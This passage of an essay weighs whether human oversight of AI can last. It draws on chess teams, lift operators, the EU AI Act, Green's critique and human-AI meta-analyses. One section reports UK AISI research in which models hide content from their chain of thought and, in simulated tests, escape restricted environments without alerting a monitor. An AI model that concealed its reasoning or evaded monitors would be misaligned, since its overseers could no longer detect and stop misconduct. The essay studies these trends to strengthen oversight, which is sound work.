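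The advantage may have been smaller than these results suggest. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a stronger program from 2013 to judge the moves in all eight main tournaments. The teams chose the move it rated best more often than programs playing alone did in the same years, but the teams' errors were slightly larger on average.

By 2014 the teams' lead over programs playing alone was narrow. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 rounds of a tournament, teams led programs by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. The teams had also played White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. If they had played each colour equally often and kept the same scoring rate with each, they would have taken about 54 percent of the points instead of 56. With only 37 decisive games, chance could explain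 a lead of that size.

Since then, people have had very little to add to the programs' play. In correspondence chess, players have days to think and may use programs. Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error (*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, 2023). The winner of the fifth championship, before computers mattered, had twelve more wins than losses. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98 percent of games in many correspondence tournaments now end in draws.

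So many draws show that whatever people contribute rarely changes the result, though people may still contribute something, because two very strong sides would usually draw anyway.

The useful human skill also changed. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 players through 3,281 tournaments between 2000 and 2017. In ordinary chess, a player rated about 183 points higher was roughly 22 percentage points more likely to win. When the same people played with programs, their own ratings made almost no difference. They still differed in how well they chose, adjusted and managed the programs, but this ability was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their skill at chess.

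Shoresh's simulations suggest the same conclusion. In them, a person and a program could in principle improve on each other considerably, but an expert could identify only a small share of the opportunities to do so, and extra chess knowledge soon stopped helping.

This seems to contradict Bainbridge, who thought that supervisors needed to keep the skills of the job they supervised. But a chess player never has to take over from a working program, whereas a pilot has to take over when the autopilot disconnects, and being good at choosing autopilots would not help with that. The chess results therefore apply best to supervisors who only check or select a machine's output. For them, the period in which a person could still help a superior machine lasted perhaps 15 to 20 years, and no regulator prolonged it.

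### Job titles and the last supervisor

A job title can survive after the job no longer consists of supervising a machine. Some expensive New York apartment buildings still employ lift operators, although a property executive told The New York Sun that any six-year-old could press the button. The newspaper's *Today’s Elevator Operators May Do More Than Just Push Buttons* calls the operators "largely vestigial", a sign of a building's wealth.

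The opposite has happened to programmers and airline pilots, who have kept their titles while supervision has taken up more of their work. Statistics based only on job titles would not show that change, and would still count a job as supervisory after it had turned into hospitality.

People can also easily confuse whether machines have a supervisor with how many supervisors there are. A company that goes from one supervisor per machine to one for every 1,000 machines loses 99.9 percent of the supervising jobs, but it can still truthfully say that a human is always in charge.

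Robotaxi companies are partway through this change, and lifts have completed it. A modern lift usually has an emergency button that connects trapped passengers to a person at a call centre. That person responds to requests from many lifts, much as a Waymo assistant responds to requests from cars. Bessen's count does not include these call-centre workers as lift operators.

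## Whether human oversight of AI can last

"Human oversight" can mean paid work, such as reading scans, approving an agent's commands or checking its finished tasks. It can also mean the authority of a few people to set limits on an AI system, audit it and stop it. The work can disappear while the authority remains, as it has with lifts. Few landlords still employ lift operators, but a safety inspector can close a lift.

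The amount of paid checking depends on how much AI produces and how much of it people look at, but exercising authority over a model takes roughly the same work at any scale, because a decision to withdraw it applies to every copy. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, explains that monitoring can detect worrying behaviour and then trigger an automated safeguard or a human review. Suppose agents take ten million actions a day, an automated monitor flags one in 10,000, and a person needs six minutes to review each flag. The reviews take 100 hours a day, enough for about 23 full-time workers at 1,600 hours a year. A monitor that flagged one in 100,000 would need two or three. With either monitor, somebody still has to decide what it should look for and whether to shut the agents down after a serious alarm.

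The people who make those decisions have to understand the evidence. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. An official who reads an audit needs to know what the auditors could have missed. Someone monitoring a model has to recognise when to stop it, because the power to stop it adds nothing to safety otherwise. An investigator has to tell a true explanation from a merely plausible one.

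Mitchell (2026), in *Beyond Symbolic Control*, calls such oversight nominal rather than genuine. Much like Bainbridge, he argues that automation leaves fewer people capable of genuine oversight, though he has an interest in the argument because he runs a company that develops AI systems with built-in governance. This loss of skill is easier to repair among the few people who exercise authority over AI than among the many needed for mass checking, because a government could train a few hundred auditors and investigators even if ordinary jobs no longer did.

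### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk uses of AI. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets credit. Under *Article 14*, as published by the Commission, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. The article also names automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of it.

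The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act.

Most of these duties concern authority. Neither article sets a general number of overseers or a share of the output they must examine, and Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. A company could apparently comply by having one competent person oversee a very large number of decisions, provided the oversight was effective. Gan and Gan point out that the Act also doesn't specify how overseers should maintain their competence once AI does the routine work.

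Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, is an exception. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. If an organisation wanted to act on 100,000 matches a year and each person took three minutes per match, the checks would take 10,000 hours, or just over six full-time jobs. Twice as many matches would need twice as many workers. But EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are some of the most likely users.

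None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They take effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). EU legislators postponed the rules in 2026, partly because technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and bought time. The delay means nobody will know for several years how well the oversight duties work in practice.

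Other rules require a human decision more directly. The EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". When Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed such rules in 2021, Canada required a person to make the final decision when a federal agency used a high-risk AI system. Washington State required "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that its agencies based on facial recognition.

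### Green's case against relying on a person in the loop

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about two disputed American risk-assessment tools. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine. Others stressed that officials must be free to overrule the machine, and the strictest required meaningful human involvement.

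Green concluded that most research suggests people can't reliably perform any of the tasks that human oversight policies require of them. He also thought the policies did harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and lets the agency and its supplier shift the blame to a front-line employee. For example, a judge who follows a mistaken risk score may be held responsible for the decision despite having had no practical way to check the calculation.

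Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This would replace trust in individual reviewers with institutional authority, but Green does not want governments to drop human oversight and let algorithms decide. The proposal would also put the burden of proof on the agency, which matters because both claims are hard to prove. The agency would have a strong reason to train and test its reviewers, because it could not use the algorithm without showing that they were effective.

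Accuracy is not the only reason to involve a person. Green notes that people expect courts and welfare offices to respond to individual circumstances that no rule anticipated. A claimant may reasonably want to explain an unusual case to an official, even if officials make more mistakes on average than the software. This reason could remain however much AI improves, but it supports giving people a right to be heard rather than having a person check every decision.

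### People with AI compared with AI alone

Green relied on research about earlier algorithms, and many more experiments have followed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies.

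| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The last two rows measure differences in standard deviations, the usual spread of results within a group. If results follow a bell curve, a difference of +0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it. A difference of −0.35 means the average result from a person and AI together beats only about 36 percent of the results from whichever was better alone. The 2026 estimate's 95 percent confidence interval, −0.52 to −0.18, includes the earlier figure, so the two analyses don't show that the disadvantage has grown.

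AI therefore usually helps people, but an employer already using whichever of the two performs better alone would on average get worse results by combining them. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. It also comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. Comparing the team with whichever partner scored higher slightly favours that partner, since some of its lead will be luck. Most oversight of dangerous systems aims to prevent rare disasters, and an average score on ordinary tasks hardly measures how well it does that.

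Teams did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments, because the studies differed in many other ways. But it agrees with the radiology experiment in which most X-rays were best left to either a radiologist or the AI alone.

The 2026 analysis is itself an example of people keeping authority while giving up most of the checking. AI agents screened 15,495 records, chose 420 papers and extracted the data. The researchers set the criteria in advance and took responsibility for the conclusions, but checked only 30 papers at each of three stages. Even if a check of 30 papers found no errors, the error rate could still be almost 10 percent. An agent from a different family of models checked a larger sample, but the researchers acknowledge that different models may make similar errors.

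### AI that is harder to monitor

Any oversight of an AI system depends on being able to tell what it is doing. People or other AI models can monitor an agent by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

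One reason human oversight of AI may not last is that models can do more without writing down their reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, one recent model solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. In simulated tests, they escaped a restricted environment more often than earlier models did without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions.

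The researchers asked for this behaviour, so the tests show what models can do, not how often they do it in ordinary use. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI also expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. The forecast draws on two effects of how models are built: models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and some later training can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect.

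Hiring more reviewers would not solve this problem, because they would all be reading the same uninformative text. The few people with the power to stop a system would also have less evidence to act on. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. A regulator could apply that principle by requiring developers to show, before releasing a model, that monitors can still detect specified kinds of misconduct.

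### Three forecasts for human checking

Catalini and colleagues expect human checking to remain scarce and valuable, because AI produces more work than people can read and AI checkers may have the same blind spots. But in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, the automated check did far better than people. People have a clearer advantage in saying what they want. That judgement may keep its value, but it takes much less time than checking every step.

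Others see human checking as a stage that will end when AI checks better than people do. Chess went through such a stage, and the meta-analyses suggest that adding a person to a stronger machine often makes the result worse. UK AISI says it is already typical to use one advanced agent to monitor another. But chess players learn who won at the end of every game, whereas a bank may wait years to learn whether its software refused good borrowers. To establish that an AI checker is better than a person, somebody first has to decide what counts as a mistake and find out which cases contain one.

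That work doesn't end when the AI checker takes over. Gan and Gan warn that a checker can fail without anyone noticing if the cases it handles come to differ from those it was tested on. They recommend testing it regularly on new cases from current work, with answers established independently. If people prepared 1,000 cases every three months and needed an hour to establish each answer, the tests would take 4,000 hours a year, or two and a half full-time jobs. They would take the same number of hours even if the system's output grew a hundredfold.

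Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't seem to forbid companies from using AI to check AI, since an AI monitor could be a tool that helps a person oversee a system. Policymakers can still decide what evidence to require before companies do this. A sensible minimum would be tests showing that the AI checker catches more of the serious errors than the people it replaces, and that it doesn't miss the same errors as the system it checks. The rules could also reserve the power to change or switch off both systems for people who don't rely entirely on those systems for information.

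The remaining forecast is that competent oversight will last only where institutions pay for it. Skilled overseers cost money every year and seem to contribute little while the automated checker works. Reactor operators keep practising because the law makes their employers pay for the practice. This forecast fits the older industries best, but paying overseers doesn't guarantee they can do the job. New York apartment buildings still pay lift operators whose skill nobody needs, and an AI company could similarly employ overseers who approve everything.

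It's also possible to overstate how much skill people will lose. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They consider it an open question whether generative AI will differ, since it can do the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. If some uses of AI teach people to check its work, institutions won't have to pay for as much separate training.

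### Remedies from older industries

Required practice is the most direct way to preserve skill. Gan and Gan suggest adapting the rules for reactor operators to require a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the amount of practice on how many errors people must be able to catch, not on a fixed number of hours. If 20 reviewers each spent 5 percent of their time working without AI, it would cost one full-time salary. A demanding target could cost much more. In the middle case of Gan and Gan's model, catching 90 percent of errors without AI takes about 3.4 times as much skill as the organisation would choose to keep. Accepting false alarms on 20 percent of sound items instead of 5 percent would reduce this to about 1.7 times.

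Overseers could get practice without doing the old job. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education that found simulation with deliberate practice better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. Trainee overseers could similarly investigate simulated incidents. The exercises would have to include unfamiliar cases, because an automated checker may fail when the work changes.

Planted errors show whether human oversight is working. For AI-written research, Gan and Gan suggest inserting a sign error or an unsuitable statistical test into an analysis that people have already verified. A reviewer who catches 80 of 100 such errors probably catches between 72 and 88 percent of similar errors. The result doesn't measure how well the reviewer catches kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Even so, these tests are the most useful remedy to adopt first, because without them nobody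 can tell whether the other remedies are working.

Staffing minimums are harder to transfer. A regulator can count reactors, but a company can divide the same work among ten agents or a thousand, so a rule of one person per hundred agents would be easy to avoid. Counting consequential decisions, as the AI Act does for biometric matches, would work better. The rule would also have to count the right people. According to Gan and Gan, ICLR, a machine learning conference, more than doubled its reviewers between 2024 and 2025 while submissions rose by about 60 percent. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide what to accept, rose by only 32 percent, so each chair's load grew from 11.6 submissions to 14.1.

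Liability gives organisations a reason to find the cheapest effective protection, whether or not it involves people. Liability works best when victims can trace the harm to a decision, and poorly when the harm is spread thinly or appears years later. Green's warning about blame also applies here, because an organisation can treat a reviewer who bears the liability as a substitute for a safe system. If the organisation bears it instead, managers have a reason to give reviewers enough time and information, though a company may still choose to risk a very rare disaster.

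An organisation that can stop safely has less need for all of these. Gan and Gan note that it may need few skilled people in reserve, or none, if it can delay decisions or suspend a service until its checker works again. A company could pause a software-writing agent for a day without losing much. A hospital or an electricity grid can't simply stop. Before handing work to AI, it would need either enough people who can still do that work or a second automated system that doesn't fail along with the first.
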